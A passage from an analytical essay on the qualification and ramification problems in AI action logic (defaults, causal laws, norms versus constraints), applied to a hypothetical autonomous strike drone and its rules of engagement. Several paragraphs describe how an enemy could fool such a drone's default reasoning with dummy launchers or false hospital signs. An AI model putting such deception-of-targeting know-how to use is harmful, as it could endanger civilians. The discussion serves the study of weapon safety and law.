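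The repair also handles random outcomes. Suppose that leaving the glue exposed to the air may or may not dry it out. If Robbie keeps the glue covered, it can assume that the glue is usable. Once Robbie has exposed it, the default no longer applies, because dried glue would now have a cause. Robbie then can't conclude that gluing will work, so a careful planner would keep the glue covered.

Causes are a better basis for defaults than lateness, because people judge whether a surprising story is plausible by looking for a cause. *Reasoning about Action* (2011), which uses a logic of competing arguments, encountered the same anomalous models in the potato example and removed them with a similar distinction between failures with and without a cause. But someone has to write the causal laws. If nobody has told Robbie that glue makes blocks immovable, it will glue A down and still plan to move it.

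### When an action fails

The same defaults help a robot work out what went wrong. Suppose that Robbie tries to move A onto B, both blocks are clear, and the move fails. The assumptions that A is movable and that the gripper works can't both be true, so there are two kinds of extension, one in which A isn't movable and one in which the gripper doesn't work.

A designer may know which fault is more likely. Manufacturers make toy blocks to be moved, so a broken gripper is more likely than an immovable block. Thielscher used a version of default logic with priorities, in which the assumption that a block is movable outranks the assumption that a gripper works. When both assumptions can't be true, Robbie gives up the one about the gripper. The designer has to rank the assumptions but doesn't need to know how often either fault occurs.

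Some failures are accidents that won't recur. A block may slip from the gripper once, or it may be slippery and fall every time. Thielscher ranked one accident as more likely than a lasting fault in the block, but two accidents with the same block as less likely than a lasting fault. If Robbie drops a block, it should try again. If the block falls a second time, Robbie should conclude that it can't carry that block. Ranking assumptions individually can't express this preference, which reverses when the number of accidents goes from one to two, so Thielscher ranked sets of assumptions instead.

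Sometimes no known fault explains a failure. In the 1996 paper, Thielscher called such failures "miraculous" and considered them only when every explanation in the robot's theory had been ruled out. A miraculous failure shows that the theory is incomplete, but not what is missing.

Martin and Thielscher, in *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, built recovery from failed actions into a programming language for robots. The program plans on the assumption that no outside cause will interfere, then carries out the plan one action at a time. If an action fails, the program searches for an explanation, starting with the likeliest, adds it to its description of the world and makes a new plan. They tested this on a LEGO robot that delivered objects between "offices" on a sheet of cardboard, following black lines and counting bright markers. In one run, nothing seemed wrong until long after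 the robot had missed a marker. The program then inferred the earlier mistake, calculated where the robot must be and found a new route.

The procedure succeeded in tracing a failure to an earlier mistake, but the setting was easy. There were only two kinds of abnormality, the programmers had defined both in advance, and the worst possible outcome was a late delivery. The procedure works only if the robot can notice a failure and then correct it, and a drone that has destroyed the wrong vehicle can't correct that by making a new plan.

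### Two other formal methods, and the cost of defaults

Lifschitz's 1987 paper, which according to Thielscher exposed the flaw, also proposed a solution that used causes before Thielscher's did. Lifschitz described the causal connections between actions and changes directly in the axioms and found that simple forms of circumscription were then enough for both the frame problem and the qualification problem.

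*A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem* (Kartha, 2001) keeps the situation calculus but changes how circumscription applies to it. It uses *Nested Abnormality Theories*, which arrange axioms in levels and apply circumscription separately at each level. This makes it possible to combine a solution to the frame problem with one to the qualification problem.

Kvarnström and Doherty (2000), in *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints*, used a logic with explicit times. Some of its fluents have a default value and return to it as soon as nothing keeps them at another value. They used these fluents to represent actions that normally work. In their test case, three businessmen try to board a plane. Boris has a gun in his pocket and can't board, Dimiter is drunk and may or may not be able to, and Erik boards without trouble.

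Kvarnström and Doherty assumed for this case that they knew every reason why an action might fail. Their method makes these reasons easy to add or remove, but that is different from handling unknown ones. They also doubted that any single solution is best, since a method that predicts well may explain failures poorly. Thielscher's theory does both, but it lacks a comparable treatment of actions that take time and overlap.

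Reasoning with defaults is also computationally hard. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) reports that reasoning with circumscription is harder in general than ordinary propositional reasoning. *Complexity of Nested Circumscription and Abnormality Theories* (Cadoli et al., 2001) proves that reasoning with the nested theories Kartha used is PSPACE-complete, so no fast general method is known, although it identifies easier special cases.

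Thielscher pointed out, but did not solve, a related problem. Before a standard theorem prover can assume that nothing is abnormal, it has to confirm that none of the known obstacles follows from the facts. The robot no longer has to inspect the tailpipe for a potato, but its computer still has to check whether the facts imply that one is there. Martin and Thielscher's program avoids much of this work by looking for outside causes only after an action has failed.

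### Evidence that never arrives

McCarthy acknowledged that a conclusion reached by circumscription is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. He suggested that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on its plan, but circumscription doesn't determine where to look or when to stop.

Suppose the drone in the example rule assumes by default that no protected object lies within 200 metres unless its camera shows one. On a clear morning, the camera covers the whole circle and shows no hospital, so the software concludes that no protected object is there. It reaches the same conclusion on a smoky morning when the camera covers only a fifth of the circle, because it has no record of a protected object in either case. As the view gets worse, the drone becomes less likely to detect a protected object that would require it to hold fire.

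A designer could add a law that smoke makes the camera abnormal, but the software would then have to detect the smoke. A lens that slipped out of focus in a way nobody foresaw would still count as normal. Kvarnström and Doherty noted that faulty sensors can leave a robot unaware that something is blocking its action.

The alternative is to make the condition an ordinary precondition, so that the drone has to establish that the whole circle is clear. Like the robot that inspects the tailpipe before every journey, the drone would be delayed by its checks, and it would often come home without firing. The delay is worth accepting for this condition because a wrong assumption about a hospital can kill its patients, whereas a driver who wrongly assumes that the tailpipe is clear loses a few minutes. The law of war also has a default that favours the civilian in cases of doubt.

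Thielscher's methods for explaining failures wouldn't catch the mistake either, because they start from an unexpected result. If the drone misclassifies a bus as a launcher and hits it, the missile flies normally and the vehicle burns, exactly as predicted, so the software detects no failure to explain.

An enemy can exploit default reasoning by parking a dummy launcher that supplies the evidence the drone is looking for, and hiding whatever would show that it is fake. A better dummy leaves less evidence to overturn the default assumption that the launcher is real. The enemy can also protect a real launcher by planting false signs of a hospital beside it.

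## The ramification problem: working out the indirect effects of an action

To predict that a glued block would stay put, Robbie had to work out an indirect effect of gluing. The most natural method, changing as little as possible, gives wrong answers.

### The cost of writing every effect down

An action can set off a long chain of indirect effects. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, imagined someone switching off a lamp. In the dark, somebody walks into a chair, and the chair falls into a television set, which implodes and triggers the fire alarm. Thielscher suggested, as a rough guide, that an action's effects extend to the point where somebody could intervene, for instance by catching the chair. By that test, a missile's impact is an effect of launching it if nobody can call the missile back.

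Researchers, including Varzinczak, usually credit the ramification problem to J. J. Finger's 1987 Stanford thesis. According to Thielscher, the thesis was instead about using the logical consequences of a planner's goal, which Finger called ramifications, to narrow the search for a plan. Ginsberg and Smith suggested the name "ramification problem" a year later.

The simplest approach would be to write every effect into the action's own description, with a separate entry for each set of circumstances. But if an effect depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, a full table may need 2²⁰ entries, or 1,048,576. In Thielscher's example, a master switch serves n lamps, each of which also has its own switch and lights only when both switches are closed. A table for the master switch needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, one for each combination of switch settings, so 20 lamps require 2,097,152 laws.

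Thielscher instead described each lamp separately. Closing either of its switches turns the lamp on if the other is closed, and opening either turns it off. That makes four laws per lamp, or 80 for all 20. These laws are also easier to maintain than the table, because the designer can add a lamp by writing four new laws without changing the existing ones, but might have to rewrite every entry in the table.

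### The suitcase

Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, used a suitcase with two latches and a spring that opens the lid when both latches are up. The suitcase obeys this state constraint:

If Up(left, s) and Up(right, s), then Open(s)

Suppose that the left latch is up, the right latch is down and the suitcase is closed. Someone then raises the right latch. If nothing else changed, both latches would be up and the suitcase would still be closed, which the constraint rules out. Something else has to change, and people know from experience with suitcases that the lid opens.

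A program could try to find this out by minimal change. It would accept a new state if the state contains the action's direct effects, satisfies the constraints and changes no more fluents than necessary. Opening the lid passes this test, because it changes only one fluent besides the right latch. But the left latch could drop instead while the lid stays shut. That also satisfies the constraint and changes only one further fluent, so the test gives the program no basis for choosing between the two outcomes.

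The wrong answer arises because the constraint allows inferences in several directions. It implies that if the right latch is up and the suitcase is closed, then the left latch is down. Someone looking at a closed suitcase can soundly infer this, but raising one latch doesn't make the other drop. Thielscher's diagnosis was that such a formula lets a reasoner treat some facts as evidence for others but contains no information about causation.

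An earlier remedy sorts the fluents by how readily they change. Lifschitz used it in 1990 on a similar puzzle with two switches and a lamp. If lids change more readily than latches, a program will infer that the lid opens rather than that a latch drops. This works for the suitcase, but Thielscher designed a circuit in which one switch fits neither category.

The circuit has three switches, A, B and C. A lamp is on when A is up and B is closed. A relay, which is a switch worked by an electromagnet, is active when A is down and C is closed, and an active relay pulls B open. At the start A is down, B is closed and C is open. When someone closes C, the relay should become active and open B. But if switches are ranked as changing less readily than lamps and relays, the program also accepts a state in which A moves up by itself, the relay stays off and the lamp lights. In both states exactly one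 switch besides C has moved. Ranking B below A would remove the wrong answer, but the designer would have to work out by hand how the circuit behaves to know that B needs the lower rank, which was supposed to be the program's job.

### From "implies" to "causes"

Three theories published between 1995 and 1997 gave the laws a direction. Lin added an expression, Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. The suitcase law becomes:

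If Up(left, s) and Up(right, s), then Caused(Open, true, s)

Lin then used circumscription to assume that nothing is caused unless a law requires it, and added the rule that a fluent keeps its value unless something causes it to change. Raising the right latch causes that latch to be up. No law makes the left latch drop, so it stays up. Under the suitcase law, both latches being up causes the lid to open.

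In an online discussion, a researcher objected that Lin's "caused" had no clear meaning. The computer scientist Erik Sandewall replied with Lin's definition, under which a fluent is caused "by something unspecified" to have its value. The definition is thin, but it is enough for the suitcase example, where the law only has to let the latches affect the lid and not the reverse.

McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, made the same move in a different way. Earlier theories had counted a change as a ramification if the action implied it, and McCain and Turner required that the action cause it. They wrote causal laws as one-way rules of inference. From "both latches are up" a program may infer "the lid is open", but from "the lid is closed" it may infer nothing about the latches. A proposed new state S′ is then possible if it satisfies this equation:

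S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢_C L}

S is the state before the action and E is the set of direct effects. S ∩ S′ contains the facts that the action leaves unchanged. L stands for any fluent or its negation, and ⊢_C means "one can derive, using the causal laws C". So the new state has to consist of exactly what follows from the direct effects and the unchanged facts. Mathematicians call such a state a fixed point, because putting it into the right-hand side gives the same state back. There are four states in which the right latch is up, and only one passes:

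| Proposed state | Unchanged facts | What follows from them and "right up" | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left up, right up, open | Left up | Left up, right up, open | Yes |
| Left down, right up, closed | Closed | Right up, closed | No, nothing makes the left latch drop |
| Left up, right up, closed | Left up, closed | Left up, right up, open and closed | No, this is a contradiction |
| Left down, right up, open | None | Right up | No, neither other change has a cause |

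If the program treats the constraint as an ordinary sentence of logic, the state with the dropped latch also passes, because "closed" and "right up" then imply "left down". McCain and Turner proved that this version of the test accepts exactly the same states as minimal change. They also proved that replacing the constraints with one-way laws can remove accepted states but never add any.

One-way laws are not enough if a theory still requires minimal change in the old sense. Gerhard Brewka and Joachim Hertzberg combined the two in 1993, and McCain and Turner tested the combination with an example in which an action puts either water or wine on a dinner table. The host has no wine, and having no wine causes there to be none on the table. McCain and Turner's equation allows only water, while Brewka and Hertzberg's theory also allows a state in which the host has suddenly acquired some wine.

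### Applying the laws one at a time

McCain and Turner's equation tests a state that someone has already proposed. Thielscher's theory constructs the state step by step. Its laws have the form "this change causes that change, if a condition holds", and the suitcase needs two:

Up(left) causes Open, if Up(right)

Up(right) causes Open, if Up(left)

The program applies the action's direct effects to the state and records them in a separate list of effects so far. It then looks for a law whose cause is on the list, whose condition is true and whose result is still false. It applies that law, adds the result to the list and looks again. It stops when no law applies. If every state constraint is now satisfied, the final state is a possible outcome of the action. If a constraint is still violated, it rules out the action instead of adding an effect to it.

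In the suitcase example, the list starts with only "right latch up". The law that starts from the right latch applies, because the left latch is up and the lid is closed. The lid opens, no other law applies, and the program stops with the correct answer.

The list is necessary because the same intermediate state can call for opposite corrections. In another of Thielscher's examples, a spring connects two switches so that they can't both be closed. If one is closed and someone closes the other, the first should spring open. Whichever switch the person closes, the program passes through a state with both closed, and only the list records which one the person moved.

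Thielscher's method generates these laws from the state constraints and a list of which fluents can directly influence which, so designers don't have to write them by hand. The suitcase constraint involves three fluents, and when a change to one of them violates it, a change to either of the others could satisfy it again. That makes six possible laws, including "raising the right latch causes the left latch to drop, if the lid is closed". Once the designer specifies that each latch can influence the lid and that there are no other influences, only the two correct laws remain. Generating the laws can take exponential time in the worst case. But if each constraint involves only a few fluents, as is common in large systems, the number of laws grows in proportion to the size of the system.

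### Order and loops

Thielscher proved that this procedure finds every result that McCain and Turner's equation allows, as long as each law has a definite conclusion, but it sometimes finds others too. Suppose that closing switch A now powers both the lamp and the relay, and that B and C are already closed. The relay pulls B open and the lamp goes off, but the lamp may flash before the relay acts. A light detector that stays on once triggered may or may not catch the flash, so the procedure finds a result for each case.

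The procedure finds both outcomes. If it applies the relay's laws first, the lamp never lights, but if it turns the lamp on first, the detector's law can apply before the lamp goes off again. McCain and Turner's equation accepts only the state in which the detector stays off, because the lamp is off in the final state and nothing else there could have triggered the detector. Thielscher called this too optimistic, and the criticism is right wherever a brief event has a lasting effect. Lin's theory has the same limitation because it also minimises change.

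The order matters only because it affects which laws can apply. Thielscher proved that if the program applies the same laws in two different orders, it ends in the same state. To find every possible outcome, the program still has to try the different orders, and a planner then has to allow for all the results.

Laws can also form loops, many of which are harmless. The two switches on a spring influence each other, but the program stops after one correction. An earlier method by Charles Elkan couldn't rule out that two fluents that influence each other would change together without a cause. Thielscher's procedure rules this out because it applies a law only after the law's cause has occurred.

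Pressing the button of an old-fashioned electric doorbell sends a current through an electromagnet, which pulls a contact open. This stops the current, so the contact springs shut and the cycle repeats for as long as the button is pressed. Suppose the designer writes one constraint that current flows if and only if the button is pressed and the contact is shut, and another that the contact is shut if and only if no current flows. While the button is pressed, no state satisfies both, so the procedure switches the current on and off forever without finding a result. Thielscher took a missing result as a hint that the action is impossible, but pressing a doorbell is possible. The designer would have to drop the two constraints and make "the bell is ringing" a fluent of its own.

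In *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, Herzig and Varzinczak examined the main theories that attach causes to fluents and found that all of them fail when an action has both random and indirect effects. They proposed a weaker relation of dependence, under which an action may change a fluent but does not have to.

### Deriving effects from an ontology

In July 2026, Sharafi and Shahbazi's *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* took a different approach that uses no causal laws. It starts with an ontology, a set of definitions and general laws about the kinds of things in a domain, written in the logic behind a standard language for web data. An action only deletes and inserts stated facts. A reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions, then works out everything else from the updated facts.

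In the running example, a person is cleared to enter a laboratory if and only if they are trained and have a pass. The rule for issuing a pass inserts only the fact that the person has a pass. If the person is already trained, the reasoner derives that they are cleared, although no rule mentions clearance.

Sharafi and Shahbazi proved that the indirect effects of an action are exactly what follows logically from the updated facts. When these facts are consistent, a new conclusion can appear only if the action added a new fact. An old conclusion can disappear only if the action removed at least one fact from every minimal set of stated facts that supported it. A designer can also add new definitions without changing the rules for actions.

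The theorem assumes that the ontology stays fixed and that the reasoner is always right. Deciding whether a set of facts in this logic is consistent is possible in principle but 2NEXPTIME-complete, so no computer could solve the worst cases in practice. Five existing reasoners gave identical results on six small benchmarks. Some reasoners have a faster mode that updates earlier conclusions instead of starting again, but the modes Sharafi and Shahbazi could test gave some wrong answers after facts were removed.

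The theorem also excludes the difficulty that the suitcase illustrates. If the ontology declares two classes incompatible and an action puts a member of one into the other, the facts become inconsistent. Sharafi and Shahbazi pointed out that one could repair this by dropping the old fact or by refusing the action, and that the ontology provides no basis for choosing between them.

Suppose someone raises the right latch. If the stated facts don't mention the lid, the reasoner correctly concludes that the suitcase is open. But if they include "the suitcase is closed", the reasoner reports a contradiction and doesn't choose between opening the lid and dropping the latch. To avoid this, the designer has to write a rule that deletes "closed" when someone raises one latch while the other is up, which means working out the indirect effect by hand. The method therefore works well for facts that hold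 by definition, such as clearance, but it doesn't replace causal laws for physical changes that overturn a stated fact.

### Dennett's robots

All these methods compute an action's consequences from laws that someone has supplied. Knowing which consequences matter is a separate difficulty. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about three robots. Klincewicz (2015) retold the story in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* as part of an argument about weapons.

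A robot called R1 has to fetch a battery from a room that contains a bomb. R1 pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and it destroys both robot and battery. The engineers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls and that the wheels will make more turns than there are wheels, and it is still deducing when the bomb goes off. Their last robot, R2D1, is supposed to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is busy identifying the irrelevant ones.

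R1 failed to compute an indirect effect. A causal law that moving a wagon moves whatever is on it would fix this, much like the constraint about the water in the kettle. With that law, Thielscher's procedure derives in one step that the bomb will leave the room with the battery. The procedure also saves R1D1 some work. It never checks whether the walls change colour, because no law links moving the wagon to their colour.

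But the procedure doesn't show that the bomb's new position matters. If the designer has also supplied a law about wheels, the program adds "the wheels have turned" and "the bomb is outside" to the same list of effects and treats them alike. To abandon the plan, the robot needs a further rule that it must not end up next to the bomb. Somebody has to think of that rule, or the robot has to judge relevance for itself. Klincewicz, like many philosophers, calls this wider difficulty the frame problem, although logicians use the term only for the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged. Thielscher claimed only to have solved the narrow, technical versions of the frame and ramification problems.

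The logical solutions also assume that the program already has the causal laws it needs. Thielscher noted that nobody can expect a program to find an indirect effect if its description of the world contains no hint of it. In one of Varzinczak's examples, an agent has always believed that buying a coffee doesn't stop anyone else from using the machine. Then the customer ahead of it in the queue buys one and the machine goes out of order, perhaps because the coffee powder has run out. The agent could not have predicted this from its old laws.

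Klincewicz applied the story to autonomous weapons as a dilemma. A weapon that examines every possible consequence before it fires will sit idle like R1D1, while one that doesn't will act as rashly as R1. A third option is for people to decide in advance which consequences the weapon must check. The example rule does this by requiring the drone to look for protected objects within 200 metres. The drone can check that condition quickly without judging what is relevant, but the rule covers only what its drafters foresaw.

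Suppose the launcher is on a bridge that the drone's own army needs at dawn. The drone's software can predict that the strike will block the bridge only if it has a law that a burning wreck blocks the bridge it is on. Even then, the rule still permits the strike, because none of its conditions mentions bridges.

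## Impossible, ineffective or forbidden: three kinds of condition on an action

A strike on the launcher on the bridge would be possible, would destroy the launcher and would comply with the example rule. Any one of these could be false while the other two were true. The same is true of filling a kettle. If the tap has seized, nobody can fill the kettle. If the kettle has a hole in it, anyone can run water into it, but it won't fill up. If it belongs to a colleague who has asked people to leave it alone, filling it would work, but nobody should do it.

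In everyday speech, a "precondition" can be a condition for an action to be possible, to work or to be allowed. The qualification problem is about the first two, and rules of engagement are about the third. An argument that applies the problem to the rules therefore has to explain why a claim about success would also hold for permission.

### Failing to start and failing to work

Thielscher called an obstacle a strong qualification if it makes an action physically impossible, and a weak qualification if the action can go ahead but doesn't have its usual effects. The distinction comes from a 1991 paper by Michael Gelfond, Lifschitz and a colleague. Glue under a block is a strong qualification, because the robot can't move the block. Slipperiness is a weak one, because the robot can lift the block from its old place as usual, but the block falls onto the table before it reaches its destination.

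The two kinds of obstacle belong in different laws. In the case of the kettle, a seized tap affects whether filling is possible, and a hole affects only the result:

Poss(fill, s) if and only if UnderTap(s), and LidOpen(s), and not Ab(Tap, s)

If Poss(fill, s), and not Ab(Watertight, s), then Full(Do(fill, s))

A reasoner can assume by default that neither abnormality is present. Distinguishing them helps to explain failures. Suppose Robbie lifts block A off block B to put it on block C, and then sees that A isn't on C. The move was possible, so neither a stuck block nor a broken gripper can be the cause. Thielscher's laws imply that A can't be carried safely and is now on the table.

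An action can also have only some of its usual effects. In an example from *Reasoning about Action*, someone shoots a person wearing a bulletproof jacket. The gun makes a loud noise and uses up its ammunition, but the victim survives. The absence of a bulletproof jacket is therefore a condition only for killing the victim. If it were a precondition of shooting, a reasoner who knew about the jacket would wrongly expect silence. Similarly, a missile that hits a dummy launcher still explodes, throws fragments and shows the enemy that a drone is nearby.

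Kvarnström and Doherty listed several assumptions a designer might make about a failed attempt. It may have no effect, known effects, unknown effects that stop when the action does, or unknown effects that set off further events. In their airport example, a passenger who fails to board stays at the airport. For weapons, the last assumption is the safest, because a missile that loses its guidance in flight still comes down somewhere.

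### Constraints that propagate and constraints that block

State constraints can make an action impossible as well as give it indirect effects. In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith considered the constraint that two objects can't be in the same place. If a robot tries to move block A to where block B stands, B may prevent the move, but a powerful enough arm would knock B aside, making B's new position an indirect effect. If the blocks are joined like a dumbbell, B moves out of the way with A unless a third block stands behind it. The constraint holds in every case, so it can't determine which will occur. The same is true of the constraint that no engine runs with a blocked exhaust, since a potato that stops a car when stuck in its exhaust would hardly stop the space shuttle from taking off.

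Ginsberg and Smith had the designer specify, for each action, which constraints can block it. The program works out the action's result without those constraints, and if the result violates any of them, the action is impossible. They acknowledged that this doesn't predict what will happen if the robot tries the action anyway. Block A might stop against B, push it away or damage it.

In 1994 Lin and Reiter distinguished ramification constraints, which produce indirect effects, from qualification constraints, which produce preconditions. McCain and Turner retold one of their examples in a simplified form. In an ancient kingdom there are two blocks, and the emperor has decreed that at most one of them may be yellow at a time:

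Not both Yellow(1, s) and Yellow(2, s)

Block 2 is yellow, and someone wants to paint block 1 yellow. If the constraint propagates, painting block 1 changes the colour of block 2. Paint doesn't behave like that, so the constraint has to rule the action out instead. This gives painting a precondition that nobody wrote down:

Poss(paint(1, yellow), s) only if not Yellow(2, s)

The logical form of the decree doesn't show that it should block. Thielscher's two switches on a spring, which can't both be closed, obey a constraint of exactly the same form:

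Not both Closed(1, s) and Closed(2, s)

Here the constraint should propagate, because closing one switch makes the other spring open. A program draws its conclusions from the arrangement of symbols, in which "yellow" and "closed" are only labels, so somebody who knows about paint and springs has to specify whether each constraint should propagate.

McCain and Turner gave the designer a way to do so, by writing the two kinds of constraint as different one-way laws. The propagating law is that "not both yellow" always holds, and the blocking law is that "both yellow" leads to a contradiction. Under their test, a new state must consist of exactly what follows from the action's direct effects and the unchanged facts. In one candidate state, block 1 is yellow and block 2 no longer is. Both blocks have changed, so the only fact to start from is the direct effect, that block 1 is yellow. With the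 propagating law, it follows that block 2 isn't yellow, and the state passes. With the blocking law, nothing accounts for the change in block 2, and the state fails. A state with two yellow blocks fails under either law, so the blocking law leaves no possible outcome and the action is impossible. McCain and Turner proved that laws of the blocking form can only remove outcomes, never create indirect effects.

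Sometimes the direction of causation settles the matter, and the designer doesn't have to choose. Anyone who is walking is alive. If a program treats this as an ordinary constraint, an action that makes a dead man walk also brings him back to life. McCain and Turner replaced the constraint with a causal law that being dead causes someone not to walk. Under that law the action correctly has no possible outcome. In the decree example, though, neither block's colour causes the other's, so the designer has to choose. Baral's *Reasoning About Actions* (1995) proposed another language in which constraints with the same logical form can behave differently.

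Thielscher complained that Lin and Reiter, Ginsberg and Smith, and others had narrowed the qualification problem to deriving hidden preconditions from state constraints. A planner must still prove that such preconditions hold, whereas McCarthy was concerned with conditions that people assume without proof. A painter who doesn't know the colour of block 2 has to look, like a driver who has to inspect the tailpipe. *Reasoning about Action* likewise treats Lin and Reiter's problem as a special case of McCarthy's, but credits Ginsberg and Smith with formalising the original.

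The complaint is fair to Lin and Reiter but less fair to Ginsberg and Smith. Their program allows an action unless the known facts lead to a violation, so it doesn't need proof that the tailpipe is clear. They also explicitly left out obstacles that a system's language can't express. Both methods need someone to supply the relevant constraint first. For example, a constraint about colours wouldn't reveal that the paint has dried up in its tin.

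### Rules that people can break

An emperor's decree against having two yellow blocks doesn't physically prevent a robot from painting a second one. Kvarnström and Doherty noticed that treating the decree as a blocking constraint works well when the robot is making a plan, because the robot will avoid painting a second block yellow. But if someone asks what would happen if the robot painted it anyway, this treatment implies that the attempt would fail, when the sensible answer is that there would be two yellow blocks and the robot would have broken the decree. They concluded that undesirable actions probably need different treatment from blocked ones, although the technical methods could be much the same.

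A state constraint must hold in every state, but people can break a prohibition. A program that treats a prohibition as a state constraint will conclude that what the rule forbids never happens. For example, the law of war forbids using a hospital to shield weapons from attack. Suppose the software of the drone in the example rule encodes this as the constraint that no launcher ever stands beside a hospital. Once the classifier has identified a launcher, the software can prove that the large building next to it isn't a hospital, an inference that becomes more dangerous the more often the enemy uses hospitals as shields.

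The same mistake would spoil any review of the drone's conduct. If the software contains the constraint that no strike ever takes place within 200 metres of a protected object, it can prove without any evidence that last night's strikes were all far enough away.

Researchers who model norms for software agents avoid this by representing permission separately from possibility. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019), the meaning of a norm is the subset of possible courses of events that comply with it, so those that break the norm remain possible. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* uses norms to narrow the set of acts an agent may choose from. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes a norm by its type (obligation or prohibition), the condition under which it applies and the action it governs. One of its norms restricts where robots may move when another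 robot is in a particular office. A robot that breaks this norm has still moved, and the monitoring program can record a violation.

In the notation of the example rule, a violation is a strike that takes place although the strike isn't permitted:

Violation(strike(v), s) if the drone carries out strike(v) in s, and not Permitted(strike(v), s)

This definition exposes a gap in the example rule, which grants permission "if" its conditions hold. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) treats permission as the absence of a prohibition, and points out that nobody can violate a permission. A drone that strikes at noon therefore hasn't broken the example rule as written, because the rule only grants permission for strikes between 04:00 and 06:00. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* follows the common assumption that everything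 is permitted unless a norm forbids it, which would allow the strike at noon. A weapon needs the opposite default, that no strike is permitted unless some rule permits it. The drone then only misses an opportunity if the drafters forget to permit something, but the default gives no protection if they forget an exception to a permission, because the rule has already permitted the strike.

### Sorting the clauses of the example rule

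One can tell which kind of condition a clause expresses by supposing that it is false, with everything else in order, and asking what would happen if the drone fired. The table does this for each clause of the example rule. Its first two rows are physical faults, included for comparison.

| What is wrong | Can the drone fire? | Can the strike destroy a launcher? | Does the rule permit the strike? |
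|---|---|---|---|
| The missile is frozen to its rail | No | No | Yes |
| The missile's fuse is faulty | Yes | No | Yes |
| The radio link is working | Yes | Yes | No |
| The vehicle is just outside the area | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is 06:30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A school is 150 metres away | Yes | Yes | No |
| The classifier is only 70% confident | Yes | Yes, if the vehicle is a launcher | No |

The frozen missile is a strong qualification and the faulty fuse is a weak one. The rule mentions neither, and all five of its clauses are conditions on permission. Only the clause about confidence is closely connected to success, since a strike on a bus can't destroy a launcher, but that clause concerns the classifier's score rather than what the vehicle is. A drone can therefore succeed without permission by firing at a real launcher on a score of 70%, or fail with permission by firing at a bus on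 a score of 95%.

The example rule therefore contains no preconditions in McCarthy's sense. His observation that people can always think of another obstacle to crossing a river implies that the drone's missile may fail for reasons nobody listed, but not that a strike may be wrong for such reasons.

### The missing premise

Applying the qualification problem to rules of engagement requires the further assumption that the exceptions to a permission are as open-ended as the obstacles to an action.

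Not every permission has open-ended exceptions. In chess, a player may castle, moving king and rook in a single turn, if neither piece has moved before, no piece stands between them, and the king is not in check and does not cross or land on an attacked square. Nobody will discover a further exception, because the rules of chess completely determine what is legal. The physical act can still go wrong in an open-ended number of ways, such as the player knocking over the king. A player may also castle illegally without anyone noticing.

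Although people make permissions, unlike the obstacles in a river, a drafter can't make a rule of engagement complete simply by declaring that no other conditions count, because the drafter doesn't have the final say. Rules of engagement can't authorise what the law of war forbids, and the commanders and governments whose purposes they serve may object to a strike that satisfies every clause. The premise is therefore more plausible for rules of engagement than for chess, although only real rules and cases can show how many exceptions the rules leave out.

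If the premise is true, the remedies for the qualification problem still need some adjustment. Tenenberg and Weber could measure how often a car starts without knowing what keeps it from starting, because anyone can hear whether the engine is running. But nobody can tell from a burning vehicle whether the commander would have called off the strike. To measure how often the commander would have done so, someone has to describe each strike to the commander and ask.

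## Rules of engagement and the exceptions they do not list

Officers and lawyers who draft rules of engagement don't try to write down every exception. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a reference work for American military lawyers, advises against restating the law of war in the rules, except for points that a commander wants to stress for a particular operation. It also advises against heavily qualified language, because soldiers have to remember the rules and apply them under stress. Drafters who write that soldiers may attack enemy launchers therefore assume that every reader already knows not to shoot a crew that surrenders.

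A drone given only the ROE would lack everything the drafters took for granted. They could easily close part of that gap by listing every exception they know of, since a computer can retain a long list under fire. But if exceptions to a permission are as open-ended as the obstacles to crossing a river, drafters will never know them all.

### How permissions are worded

Much of the American standing rules of engagement is secret, although the general part, dated 2005, is public. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains a menu of rules that any country can use, with the word "SPECIFY" wherever a drafter has to fill in details. Under its rule 30A, forces may attack "declared hostile forces and other military objectives" within a specified area. A note under the rule defines the hostile forces as the combatants of a named country, civilians taking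 a direct part in the fighting, and any others the drafter adds.

Another note, at the end of that group of rules, requires all such attacks to comply with the law of war. It gives medical personnel, military chaplains and people who are out of the fight as examples of those whom forces may not attack. These are only examples, so the reader has to find the rule's other exceptions in the law. Cole and colleagues also left spare numbers in every group, because they could not foresee every rule that a mission might need.

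Some rules of engagement are much closer to something a computer could check. A drafter can require forces to identify a target by any combination of twelve means, including thermal imaging, the target's flight path and its reply to an electronic query. Even this list ends with a catch-all for other means of identification.

The two handbooks differ on what commanders may do when the ROE don't cover an action. Cole and colleagues tell commanders to assume that they have no authority beyond self-defence. The American rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that no superior has restricted or reserved. If drafters forget to mention a new kind of weapon, commanders can't use it under the first approach but can under the second.

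### Hostile intent

Unlike Rule 30A, which depends mainly on what the target is, rules on self-defence depend on what it is doing. Under the American rules, a unit may always defend itself against a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of imminent force). Imminent need not mean immediate, and commanders judge whether force is imminent from "all facts and circumstances known to U.S. forces at the time". Because this test covers all the known facts, it can't be written as a list of particular ones.

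Cole and colleagues divide hostile intent into capability and intention. They list indicators, such as aiming a weapon, coming within range or ignoring a warning, but state that no checklist can determine whether intent is hostile. Someone in doubt can get more evidence by shouting, firing a warning shot or changing a ship's course to see whether the other vessel follows. Soldiers at a checkpoint use signs and barriers in the same way, because a driver's response to them is a clue to the driver's intentions.

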